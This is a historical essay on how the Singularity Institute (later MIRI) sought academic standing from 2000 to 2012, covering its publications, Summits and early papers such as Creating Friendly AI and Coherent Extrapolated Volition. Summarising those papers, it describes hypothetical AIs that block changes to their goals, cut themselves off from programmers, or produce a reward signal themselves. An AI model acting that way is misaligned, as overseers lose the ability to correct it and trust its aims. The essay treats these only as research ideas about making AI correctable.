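# How the Singularity Institute sought standing: self-published papers, book chapters, conference papers and the Singularity Summits, 2000 to 2012

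## The Singularity Institute and the routes to scholarly standing

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American charity that set out to build a machine more intelligent than people, and later turned to research and public argument about how dangerous such a machine could be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a twenty-year-old writer on AI, founded it in July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins. The founders used "the Singularity" to mean the moment when technology produces an intelligence greater than human. The organisation has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, since January 2013. Before then, it had little money and few academic credentials, and it worked on a question that universities and companies mostly ignored. It tried to get its ideas heard through papers on its own website, chapters in edited books, conference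 papers and, from 2006, a yearly public conference called the Singularity Summit.

### From building an AI to arguing for a safe one

Half a year before the founding, Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, sketched the organisation he wanted. It would build a "seed AI", a program at first less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, and then to use the intelligence it gained to redesign itself again. He set 2010 as the target but thought 2005 better, because he feared that nanotechnological weapons might otherwise destroy humanity first. One or two full-time developers would be enough to begin with, and he hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually pay for the rest. He most wanted to win over "Internet tycoons and programmers", and he worried about how chief executives, politicians, journalists and televangelists would react. Neither list includes scholars,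 and he claimed "no authority" for himself.

The three founders incorporated the Institute under Georgia law on 27 July 2000. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which quotes many of the Institute's old web pages and tax filings, gives the purpose they declared on their tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for an advanced AI designed so that its goals are, and stay, good for people. On 8 April 2001 Yudkowsky (2001), in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, told a mailing list that American donors could now deduct their gifts from tax. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, carried a fuller version of his announcement on its site as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. In it, he wrote that the Institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity"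 and that it was beginning to "evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects". Persuading other researchers was therefore a minor part of the Institute's work from the first year.

Three years later the Institute still planned to build an AI. In *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, the first issue of a bulletin for supporters, Emerson (2004) called an upcoming software project the centrepiece of the Institute's effort. The project was meant to produce the first artificial general intelligence, an AI able to handle the full range of tasks that people can. The development team had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky. The Institute had committed not to start until someone had proved that the result would be good for humanity as a whole, and the theory needed for such a proof did not yet exist. Emerson was also looking for donors to match $10,000 in gifts towards a subsistence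 salary for Yudkowsky. The donations he listed for March and April totalled less than that and included $7,000 from one person and several monthly pledges of $10. The Institute was a sponsor of the only conference in the bulletin, TransVision, the annual meeting of the World Transhumanist Association, whose members hoped to extend human abilities through technology.

Accounts differ on when the aim changed. The short history on MIRI's website dates the change to between 2000 and 2003, when Yudkowsky came to see that a smarter-than-human AI would not share human values unless somebody solved that problem first. An older copy of Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the new focus on risk to 2005. According to Timelines Wiki, the purpose stated on the Institute's tax forms became "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" in 2007, which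 still committed it to developing something, and the Institute added the aim of fostering a research community only in 2010. These dates are compatible because Yudkowsky changed his mind about the danger early, while the intention to build the machine in-house faded slowly over the rest of the decade. That second change made scholarly standing more important, since a group needs professors' good opinion much more when it wants other people to take up a problem than when it plans to write the decisive program itself.

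In February 2005 the Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area for better contact with donors and the chance to find team members and collaborators, according to a notice from its old news page preserved in a footnote to LessWrong's *The SF Bay Area* (2020). Over the following winter, the investor Peter Thiel led a campaign that matched gifts up to $100,000, ten times the sum Emerson had sought in 2004. Thiel joined the board of advisors in February 2006, and the first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University that May.

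### Leaders and a new name

Yudkowsky was the Institute's research fellow and its main author, but for most of the period other people ran it. Tyler Emerson, whose field was nonprofit management and fundraising, became executive director in March 2004. The Institute moved west and held the first Summits while he was director. Michael Vassar took over as president in February 2009. He had an undergraduate degree in biochemistry and a business degree from Drexel University, and came from a music licensing firm.

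In his opening post, now on the successor's website as MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009), Vassar promised "particular attention to the publication of research" on the potential and safety of advanced AI. His model was Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published by Oxford University Press. He also meant to find promising scholars elsewhere and support them with grants, as the Institute's Canadian branch had already done in awarding an academic prize to Shane Legg for his work on machine superintelligence. This would give the Institute a second way to gain standing, by linking its name and money to scholars who had a university's approval.

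Luke Muehlhauser joined the institute as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. He later recalled that in his first months, what he saw inside the institute had made him uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. The Computer History Museum's profile of him, *Luke Muehlhauser*, credits him with "dozens of articles" and names two, *Singularity FAQ* and *Facing the Singularity*, both web publications. The research papers it mentions were still in preparation.

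Vassar left in 2012, and in December of that year the Institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation. As part of the agreement, the Institute gave up its name to avoid confusion between the two. Its choice of a new name shows how much its leaders now cared about academic opinion. MIRI (2013) explained on 30 January that, in its market research, researchers in particular had warned that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". It also cited the general names that university departments and research institutes prefer, such as the Stanford AI Laboratory and the Institute for Advanced Study. A month later, on its new website, MIRI (2013) described a recent shift in focus away from "movement-building".

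### An author without a degree

Yudkowsky had no degree, and the copy of Wikipedia's entry calls him "mostly self-educated". This mattered because few readers can judge a long argument about machines that do not exist, and fewer will take the time to try. They look first at what the author studied, who employs him and where the work appeared. Yudkowsky's employer was a charity he had founded himself, so his credibility depended mostly on where he published.

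The effect is visible in *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a contributor's note in the online magazine Cato Unbound. It lists publications where such a note would usually mention a doctorate or a professorship. It gives no publisher for *Creating Friendly AI*, a long paper from 2001, because the Institute published it itself. For the two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, it adds "Oxford, 2008" in brackets.

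### How the channels differ

A working paper is a paper that an organisation issues itself, without outside review. A technical report is the same thing in a numbered series. The readers are mostly people who already follow the organisation. A stranger can infer only that the organisation stands behind the text, which counts for much more when it is a central bank than when nobody has heard of it. Working papers are attractive because they are quick to publish and leave the writer free. Yudkowsky released version 0.9 of *Creating Friendly AI* on 18 April 2001 and version 1.0 on 15 June, at whatever length he liked. A

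 preprint on arXiv, a public server that researchers in physics, mathematics and computing use to circulate papers, is similar. Its moderators check that a submission is of the right kind and in the right category, but not whether it is correct.

The editors of an edited volume, a book of chapters by different authors, choose its contributors. They usually invite people they know or have read, comment on the drafts, and take the collection to a publisher, which may send the proposal or the whole manuscript to outside readers. Publication therefore shows that one or two editors thought a chapter's author worth including, and that a press trusted the editors. Much of the chapter's standing comes from the press's name, even though the press may have looked closely at the book and hardly at all at the single chapter. This route is promising for an outsider because it takes only one sympathetic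 editor, but it can be slow. Yudkowsky announced a draft of "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" in April 2002, and the book that contains it came out in 2007.

Conference papers are harder to interpret as a sign of standing because their weight varies so much between fields. A programme committee issues a call for papers, volunteers review the submissions, and the accepted authors present their work to specialists. The organisers may then publish the papers as proceedings. In computer science, the leading conferences reject most submissions, and a paper there can count for as much as a journal article. In philosophy, committees often select talks from abstracts alone, and a talk adds little to a career. Small and new conferences in any field depend on attracting papers.

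Journals screen work the most strictly. The editor sends a submission to independent specialists, often two or three, who commonly do not know who wrote it. They recommend rejection, revision or acceptance, and the process can take a year or more. Readers of an accepted article know that people with no stake in the author found the argument sound enough to print. Acceptance also puts the article into the indexes and libraries where later scholars search. Anonymous review hides an author's lack of a degree, which in principle makes journals the fairest route for someone without one. But referees expect an author to know the literature and write in the manner of the field, which people mostly learn to do in graduate school.

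When it organised a public conference, the Institute selected the speakers rather than being selected itself, and nobody reviewed what it had to say. Any authority it gained came from the guests and the host. The press release that Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* names Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program before the Institute as making the announcement, and the page for reserving seats had a Stanford address. A conference can also reach journalists, investors and students who would never read a volume of proceedings, but it leaves little that a scholar can cite.

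### The publication record

MIRI's publication list shows how the Institute divided its written work among these channels. It contains 23 items for 2001 to 2011 and eight for 2012.

| Years | Working papers | Book chapters | Conference papers | arXiv papers | Journal articles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2008 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2009 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2010 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
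| 2011 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **2001–2011** | **7** | **3** | **11** | **2** | **0** | **23** |
| 2012 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

Fourteen of the 23 items, three chapters and eleven conference papers, were selected by people outside the institute. That is a respectable share for a group of this size, but the selectors were few, since the chapters appeared in two books and the papers came from four meetings. Seven papers came from the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in 2009 and 2010, two from its Asia-Pacific counterpart in 2009, and two from the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence. The list records the two European papers of 2009 only as presentations, with no published proceedings.

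The timing is just as uneven. In its first eight years the Institute produced five items, all by Yudkowsky alone. In the next three it produced eighteen. Yudkowsky contributed to only three of these, while Carl Shulman, a younger researcher there, wrote or co-wrote eight. The increase began in the year Vassar promised to publish more. That policy probably helped, but so did having several people who could write papers.

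The list was compiled or relabelled after the Institute was renamed, since it gives "MIRI" as the issuing body of working papers from 2001 and 2004, when no organisation of that name existed. The papers were relabelled too. The reissued *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) has the later name under the author's and a San Francisco imprint, although the Institute was still in Georgia in 2001. The list also omits Yudkowsky's hundreds of blog posts and three works that Timelines Wiki records: a version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* from September 2000, the *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* from June 2001 and *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* from January 2005. All of these were published without review, so the true share of self-published work was well above seven in 23.

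The count of zero journal articles is the most reliable figure in the table, since anyone compiling such a list to impress would have included one if it existed. The first three appeared in 2012, after people around the Institute had argued in public over whether journals were worth the trouble. Kaj Sotala wrote two of them, one with a co-author, and they appeared next to each other in the same issue of the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*. Shulman wrote the third with Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

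## Creating Friendly AI and Coherent Extrapolated Volition: long papers published by the Institute itself

The Institute published its early thinking on safe AI in two long papers on its own website, without an editor or a reviewer. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky tried to work out how to build an AI that would let people correct its goals. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) addressed what those goals should be.

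### A paper with version numbers

*Creating Friendly AI* grew out of an unfinished section of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a design document that Yudkowsky had been revising since 1998. He kept a version history at the end of the text. In January 2001 he put version 0.2, a 187-kilobyte file, online without linking to it from the Institute's website. By 9 April it had reached 744 kilobytes. Nine days later he began circulating version 0.9 among transhumanists for "open commentary" and changed the copyright notice from his own name to the Institute's. Version 1.0 came out eight weeks later and was about a fifth longer. The later reissue is 278 pages long, including a 46-page glossary.

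Yudkowsky asked academics and futurists for comments and gave an email address for them. He alone decided which comments to act on and when the paper was finished. He completed the last draft three days before version 1.0, and the two files are the same size.

### Why an AI would not hit back

Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to improve itself far beyond human intelligence, so he ruled out any safeguard that works only on a stupid or misinformed machine. He also assumed that nobody could control it by force. Safety therefore depended on the AI's goals, and he thought people usually misjudged these because they imagined the AI would have human ones.

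The main example in *Creating Friendly AI* is a punch on the nose. A person who is punched gets a rush of adrenaline and makes fists before thinking. A young AI has no such reflex. It might notice only that a fist has hit its nose and decide to stand somewhere else next time. With a better understanding of people, it could work out that the attacker meant to do damage, and then try to dodge the next blow, change the attacker's decision or remove the attacker's motive.

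Hitting back is a much less obvious idea. To think of it, the AI would have to understand enough human psychology to see that a blow can change how other people behave in future. People do not need to reason this out, because evolution gave their ancestors the reflex. The reflex has many interdependent parts that evolved over a long period of selection, and Yudkowsky argued that they would not appear in a program by accident.

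Yudkowsky often heard the objection that an AI would find retaliation useful and then build it in as an instinct to save time. He answered that fast hardware would make the instinct unnecessary. Human neurons fire about 200 times a second, so people need ready-made responses, whereas a processor that runs at two billion steps a second can work out each time whether hitting back would help. An instinct might make the AI one per cent faster at most, and it would sometimes make the AI retaliate when doing so harmed its goals. An AI that judged the change by its existing goals would reject it.

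Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to selfishness. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so it produced minds whose goals centre on themselves. He thought of this self-centredness as something selection adds to a mind. A designer who leaves it out does not have to suppress it later, and the AI is not a slave holding back its own interests. He called this difference between people and AIs the foundation of the whole design.

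The argument works against the robot rebellions of fiction, but it removes only one reason for worry. An AI without malice can still do great harm, as Yudkowsky knew. In a footnote he described a traffic-control AI that runs over pedestrians to keep the cars moving, because it has never considered that this is bad. He also allowed that a fairly stupid AI might copy the idea of punching back from human literature. That exception matters more now than in 2001, because today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

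### Goals as guesses

An AI with no interest in itself may still refuse to let anyone change its goals. To explain why, Yudkowsky distinguished supergoals, which an AI wants for their own sake, from subgoals, which it wants only because they lead to something else. Suppose an AI has three supergoals and is certain that they are right, and a programmer wants to delete the third. The AI predicts that if it allows this, its future self will work for only two of the three things it now wants, so it prevents the deletion.

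Subgoals do not cause this trouble, because an AI loses nothing by dropping a subgoal once it learns that the subgoal no longer leads where it expected. Yudkowsky wanted supergoals to work the same way. The AI would treat its current description of Friendliness as a set of hypotheses about something outside itself, like a belief about the colour of the sky. He called this "external reference semantics". A programmer's correction would then be evidence about what Friendliness really is.

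He illustrated the effect with a calculation. An AI is considering an action, X, and starts out 90 per cent confident that X is Friendly. It also has an estimate of how likely its programmers are to comment and to be right. Spread over 100,000 possible worlds, its beliefs look like this:

| | Programmer says "Friendly" | Programmer says "unFriendly" | Programmer says nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
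| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

If the programmer says that X is unFriendly, only the 9,009 worlds in that column remain possible. X is unFriendly in 9,000 of them, so this one statement raises the AI's confidence that X is unFriendly from 10 per cent to 99.9 per cent. If the programmer approves of X, the AI's confidence that X is Friendly rises from 90 per cent to 99.86 per cent. If the programmer says nothing, it rises to 95.24 per cent, because these programmers are more likely to speak up about a bad action than a good one.

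The same uncertainty gives the AI a reason to keep listening to its programmers. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, the plan has an 81 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9) of being Friendly. Doubt about the description does not affect most decisions, because it lowers the value of every option equally. But it counts against any option that would cut the AI off from its programmers, because the AI would lose the chance to find out where its description is wrong.

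Yudkowsky used four short dialogues between a programmer and an AI to show how easily a cruder design could fail. In the first, the programmer tells the AI to love its mother and father, and it proposes to turn the universe into copies of them. After a repair, it aims to satisfy the programmer, so it offers to rewire his brain. After another repair, it accepts his correction, but it has transformed the Midwest while they were talking. Only the last version asks what he meant before it acts.

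One weak point in the design is that the programmers also have to type in the AI's trust in them. Yudkowsky admitted this was circular, but thought it harmless as long as the programmers really were reliable. He also warned that attaching a probability to each goal achieves nothing by itself. If the number goes up whenever a certain signal arrives, the signal becomes the real goal, and the AI does best by producing the signal itself. Another difficulty in his reasoning is that an AI that became certain of a wrong description would have no more reason to accept correction than one that had been certain from the start.

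The figures in the table are also invented. They show what follows if an AI already has an accurate picture of what its programmers know and how honest they are. Nobody in 2001 knew how to give a program such a picture, or a concept of Friendliness for it to be uncertain about. As further protection, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI run simulations of itself with deliberate handicaps, to see whether it would still behave well. He also proposed a "flight recorder" that would keep a tamper-proof record of everything that went into the AI, so that engineers could reconstruct its whole history. He doubted the Institute could afford one at first.

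### What humanity would want

Yudkowsky later admitted that in 2001 he had concentrated on the structure of an AI's goals because he shrank from deciding their content. By May 2004 he had a proposal for the content, which he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" addresses the risk that programmers may get morality wrong. A programmer who gave an AI ten moral rules would leave out most of what people care about. Yudkowsky imagined human wants as a sum of 245 parts, of which the programmers copy only ten. The AI would ignore the rest, and might keep everyone safe by taking away their freedom. The rules would also make the morality of one moment permanent. He pointed out that many people could still remember when black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus, and he expected later generations to be just as horrified by something that seemed normal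 in 2004. He also saw no reason why the people who happened to write the program should have more say than anybody else.

Yudkowsky's solution starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Anyone who hands him box A has done as he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. The idea extends even to a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. He has no opinion on how to program one, but he would still not want a machine to cover the solar system in paperclips.

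CEV applies this to everyone alive. The AI would predict what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the person they wished to be. It would account for how people would influence one another as they matured. Then it would look for wishes that these improved versions of people shared.

The AI would measure agreement by the strength and clarity of people's wishes as well as by how many people held them, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky's example was a distant future in which people probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. This would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes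 that exist. When people's wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory to work out, the AI was to leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

He meant CEV only as a starting point. The AI would first use it to work out what program humanity would like to run next, which might be quite different. He hoped this would let the programmers make mistakes in the first version without everyone having to live with them for ever.

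The proposal depends on whether people's wishes would converge if they knew more and thought longer. Yudkowsky had no evidence that they would. He guessed that most people want to be better than they are, but called his reasoning on this point worthless. He also accepted that the method is not neutral, because somebody has to choose how the AI extrapolates, and different choices might lead to different futures. His last safeguard was a person he called the Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the AI off.

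He also made clear that CEV did not explain how to build a safe AI. He ranked choosing a goal as only the second hardest of three problems. The hardest was specifying any goal in a way that did not end in disaster. For instance, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces.

### Readers, questions and a charge for speculation

Much of the early discussion took place on SL4, a mailing list about transhumanism, superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. The list carried its first message in February 2000, according to Timelines Wiki. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised for how strange a future a person could discuss calmly. The Institute also announced papers on its own website, including CEV in August 2004, about three months after Yudkowsky wrote it. The paper's original title was *Collective Volition*.

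The Institute could reach a slightly wider public through Nanodot, the Foresight Institute's news site, which published items that readers sent in. In April 2002 Yudkowsky submitted a notice about the draft of "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", and the site ran his own description of the paper under the title *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*. The items around it were about quantum computers and tiny wireless sensors. Readers who followed technology news might come across the Institute's work there, but the notice gave them no independent opinion of it.

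*Creating Friendly AI* did come with praise from two people with doctorates, which Yudkowsky printed at the front of the text. One was Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and the chief technology officer of a company called Webmind, who called it the most intelligent writing about AI that he had read in many years. The other was K. Eric Drexler, who had written a well-known book on nanotechnology. Both men were respectable names, but they were close to the Institute's circle. Drexler chaired the Foresight Institute, and Goertzel was soon editing the book for which Yudkowsky wrote "Levels". An endorsement is also less informative than a referee's report, because it shows that someone liked the work but doesn't list what is wrong with it.

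Readers raised serious objections, and Yudkowsky printed a set of questions at the end of CEV, several with the askers' names. Samantha Atkins wanted to know why humanity should not improve itself instead of relying on a machine. He replied that CEV would give people breathing space to grow up. Another common question was whether an AI could predict people accurately without creating conscious copies of them. He thought rough predictions might be enough, but he was not sure, and told readers to ask him again in a year.

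The longest exchange was with Christian Rovner, who disliked the idea that 80 per cent of humanity might vote to take away the rights of the other 20 per cent. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a real possibility, but he refused to write a list of rights into the AI because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on everyone. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also argued that a system based on everyone's wishes could later hand power to individuals, while one that began with separate individuals could never go back. Rovner said he thought he understood, but that it still felt uncomfortable.

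The criticism was public and fairly probing, but it came from sympathetic readers. Rovner had been the Institute's volunteer coordinator since 2002, according to Timelines Wiki. Yudkowsky also chose which questions to print and gave the final reply to nearly all of them.

Yudkowsky even required anyone who wanted to speculate on SL4 about what CEV would decide, or what sort of world it would create, to donate to the Institute first. A donation of $10 bought 48 hours of discussion, $50 one month, $200 one year, and $1,000 the right to continue until the Singularity. People could still point out problems and discuss technical questions for free. Yudkowsky explained that arguing about utopia was so enjoyable that it would distract people from the real work. He may well have been right, but no scholar would expect to pay an author's employer for permission to discuss the consequences of his theory.

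### What nobody had to check

In *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, an online discussion from 2011, one commenter said that referees are supposed to prevent unreasonable claims, unfair accounts of other people's positions and one-sided summaries of earlier research. Few readers could check the Institute's papers for these faults themselves, since the papers combined AI, evolutionary psychology and moral philosophy.

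The reissued *Creating Friendly AI* lists twenty references, of which six are works of fiction and only one is a journal article about an actual AI system. A referee would have asked Yudkowsky how he knew, as he claimed in CEV, that only the Singularity Institute had even tried to make sure that humanity would not regret the programmers' choices for ever.

A moral philosopher would probably also have asked about "ideal advisor" theories. According to these, what is good for a person is what a better-informed version of that person would want for them, which is very close to Yudkowsky's idea of volition. MIRI's publication list includes Muehlhauser and Williamson's paper on the connection, but it dates from 2013, nine years after CEV.

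The papers also kept a style that most editors would have changed. Yudkowsky referred to AIs as "ve" and "ver", and tossed a coin to decide whether each person in his examples was a man or a woman. He introduced a famous result in game theory by asking readers, in a footnote, whether they had heard of it. This style makes *Creating Friendly AI* livelier than most technical reports, but it also made the paper easy for academics to dismiss. Muehlhauser later tried rewriting CEV in the language of a journal article.

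### What Yudkowsky took back

Publishing on a website allowed Yudkowsky to change his mind in public, and he did so quickly. He opened CEV with a joke that it would not be badly out of date until late June, then added that it had taken two days. He had made a substantial mistake by confusing the question of how an AI should find out what humanity wants with the question of what kind of world would be pleasant to live in. He now thought that his rules about how much agreement the AI needed belonged mostly to the second question. Applied to the first, they might make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' original design. He left the old rules in the paper, put the correction after them, and said that he might abandon CEV altogether in 2005.

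In 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that his first attempt at the theory was "not even close" to right, although he could see the beginnings of CEV in it. He later declared on his personal website that everything he had written in 2002 or before was "completely obsolete", which includes all of *Creating Friendly AI*. The page is hard to date because it uses the name MIRI but describes a book as forthcoming in late 2006. It lists CEV under "Older Essays" and says that it "takes a stab" at the question.

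Yudkowsky kept the idea of CEV but later attached a strong condition to it. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents CEV as something to attempt with a very advanced AI only if its builders are extremely confident that they can give it complicated goals.

To his credit, Yudkowsky said all this openly, but it made the papers awkward for other scholars to use. Someone who cited *Creating Friendly AI* for its account of correctable goals was relying on a theory its author had disowned, and there was no newer edition to cite instead.

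### Where the papers turned up

Even so, *Creating Friendly AI* reached at least one reader in a leading philosophy department, if a comment in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* is accurate. The commenter had read a Rutgers University dissertation on how to act when unsure what is morally right. According to the commenter, its introduction named John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and *Creating Friendly AI* as its three inspirations, and discussed Yudkowsky's paper at greater length than the other two.

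The comment does not give the dissertation's author or title. The closest match is Andrew Sepielli's *'Along an imperfectly-lighted path'* (2010), a Rutgers philosophy thesis. The university, topic and date fit, but the match is not certain. The commenter describes a thesis about strategies that are useful for many different goals, whereas Sepielli mainly argues that a person who is unsure about morality should choose the action with the highest expected value, which takes into account how bad each possible mistake would be. The comment is therefore the only source for the story about the three inspirations.

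If this is true, it shows that a philosophy student could find a self-published paper without the help of a journal, take it seriously and put it beside two classics. But it is only one case, ten years after publication, and being inspired by a paper is different from finding its argument correct.

In the same discussion, one person noted that several recent papers had cited Yudkowsky's online introduction to Bayesian reasoning. Another replied that, according to Google Scholar, both of Yudkowsky's chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* had already been cited more often, although they were much newer.

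*Creating Friendly AI* had its longest-lasting influence as the source of the term "Friendly AI". In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard quotes a chapter by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that cites the 2001 paper for the term. Hibbard thought Muehlhauser and Salamon were too pessimistic about whether machines could learn human values. He was an outsider arguing about the subject Yudkowsky had named, but he was responding to a newer text by the Institute's own staff. Later work inside the organisation also took up CEV. MIRI lists a 2010 working paper by Nick Tarleton that presents it as an approach to machine ethics.

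### *Timeless Decision Theory*

In 2010 the Institute itself published another of Yudkowsky's papers, *Timeless Decision Theory*, on how a rational agent should choose when others can predict its choice. In the standard puzzle, Newcomb's problem, a player can take two boxes or only the second. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million, but only if a very reliable predictor expected the player to take that box alone. Since the money is already in place, taking both boxes always yields an extra $1,000. Yet players who take only the second box nearly always leave much richer. Yudkowsky proposed that an agent should choose as if it were determining the result of the reasoning process that the predictor has modelled, which in this case means taking only the second box.

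The topic later moved slowly into reviewed publications. MIRI's list includes a 2017 arXiv paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on functional decision theory, a successor to timeless decision theory. In 2020, ten years after the working paper, the *Journal of Philosophy* published "Cheating Death in Damascus", by Soares and Levinstein, in the same line of work.

### New labels for old papers

MIRI now lists *Creating Friendly AI*, CEV and *Timeless Decision Theory* as working papers. Yudkowsky had described *Creating Friendly AI* as a "near-book-length explanation" and CEV as an essay. *Creating Friendly AI* first appeared as a set of linked web pages, with a printable version available from late April 2001. The current download is a neatly typeset document with MIRI's name at the top.

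The reissue's reference list gives 24 November 2012 as the date someone last consulted one of the web pages, so the new version cannot be older than that. The list also includes a 2002 article by Bostrom, published the year after Yudkowsky released version 1.0. A note about the Institute's former name must date from after the renaming, but the suggested citation still gives the Singularity Institute as the publisher. The staff most likely typeset the paper around the end of 2012 and added the new name shortly afterwards. CEV has the same heading and note.

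The numbered technical reports on MIRI's list begin in 2013 with Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, number 2013–1, and the numbers had reached ten by the end of that year. Several of these reports led to outside publication, as the papers of 2001 and 2004 never had. Report 2013–2, a survey of responses to the risks of advanced AI by Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, appeared in the journal *Physica Scripta* in 2014. Report 2014–6, "Corrigibility", returned to the question of how to make an AI accept correction and was presented at a workshop of a major AI conference in 2015. MIRI was still issuing numbered reports in 2025, when number 2025–1 discussed how governments could prevent AI from causing human extinction.

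## A book chapter and conference papers for artificial general intelligence researchers

The first people outside the Institute to publish its work came from a small group of researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Ben Goertzel, the group's main organiser, had praised *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. He co-edited the book that contains Yudkowsky's chapter "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" and helped found the AGI conference, where the Institute later presented papers. He was also the Institute's Director of Research for a time.

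### Five levels of a mind

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) presents a theory of how human intelligence works, which Yudkowsky meant as a guide to building an artificial one. He accused AI researchers of "physics envy". Physicists win Nobel Prizes by finding a simple law beneath many different events, and he thought AI researchers had spent fifty years looking for a similar law of intelligence. Each project tried one idea, such as logic or neural networks, and gave it up when no mind appeared. He compared intelligence to a body, whose organs do different jobs and depend on one another, so that losing the heart kills a person rather than making them slightly less efficient.

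Yudkowsky divided the mind into five levels, each built on the one below. The lowest is code, which does for an AI what neurons do for a brain. He thought programmers did most of their damage at this level, because they are used to turning their own thoughts about a problem directly into instructions. Many AI programs stored knowledge as a network of labels, in which "lightbulb" might have links to "glass" and "fragile". If someone replaced the labels with random codes, he pointed out, nobody could tell whether G0025 had once meant a hamburger or a chair, because the program contained no information about either except the links.

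The sensory modalities, such as sight and hearing, are the level above code. The visual part of the brain detects edges, textures and movement. It contains no knowledge of butterflies, but it can learn to recognise them. Yudkowsky thought programmers could reasonably write this level by hand, because evolution builds much of it into people. He also thought it would save an AI from storing endless facts. For example, a program that can picture a journey can see that someone who goes from A to B and then from B to C has gone from A to C, while a program that cannot needs a rule for this.

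The third level consists of concepts, which a mind draws from experience and keeps for later use. Someone who has seen many red things can recognise another one and imagine red grass. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to learn its own concepts, because a butterfly concept written by a programmer would lack the memories of butterflies and the association with fluttering that a person's concept has.

Thoughts, on the fourth level, are temporary combinations of concepts. Yudkowsky asked his readers to close their eyes and picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a pyramid with smooth edges. His mind had turned the triangle into a pyramid because a triangle is flat and a bulb is solid, and had rounded the edges because sharp glass can cut people. This took less than a second, and he could not observe how his mind had noticed or solved either problem. A program that only attaches the label "triangular" to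 the label "lightbulb" neither notices nor solves these problems.

The highest level is deliberation, in which a mind strings thoughts together to explain, predict, plan or design something.

To show what happens when researchers leave out the lower levels, Yudkowsky imagined a team that does not know how computers add and so stores every sum as a separate fact. A 32-bit number can take about four billion values, so a table covering every pair needs 2³² × 2³² entries, or about 18 billion billion. The team concludes that addition requires a vast amount of common sense, but the team needs only a short procedure for combining digits. Yudkowsky suspected that AI's trouble with common sense had a similar cause, though he admitted that the comparison did not prove it.

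He had no working program or experiment to support the theory and offered the light bulb only as an illustration. His criticism of hand-written networks of labels has held up well, but his belief that programmers would have to design a large set of specialised parts has held up less well, since today's language models learn most of their abilities through one general method, training on huge amounts of data.

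### Out of date before it was printed

Readers on the SL4 mailing list responded to the draft almost at once. A day after Yudkowsky announced it in April 2002, Houston (2002), in *RE: PAPER*, questioned a passage on the difficulty of parallel computing, based on what he had seen in computational pharmacology. The book came out five years later. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) had changed its title from *Real AI* to *Artificial General Intelligence*, after the field. In their preface, they presented the term as a new name for a body of research that had lacked one. They also wrote that the book had taken three years, although Yudkowsky's draft already described it as forthcoming in 2002.

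Before the book came out, Yudkowsky wrote on his website that he no longer thought the chapter's theory was useful for building an AI from scratch, though he still considered it "a decent hypothesis" about how human intelligence had evolved. He wrote this when he still expected the book to be published in late 2006.

The abstract of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2007) is almost word for word the one from 2002, except that "Part I" has become "Section 1", and it contains no warning of any change in Yudkowsky's views. When he changed his mind about Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), he could add a correction to the web page within days, which he could not do with a printed book.

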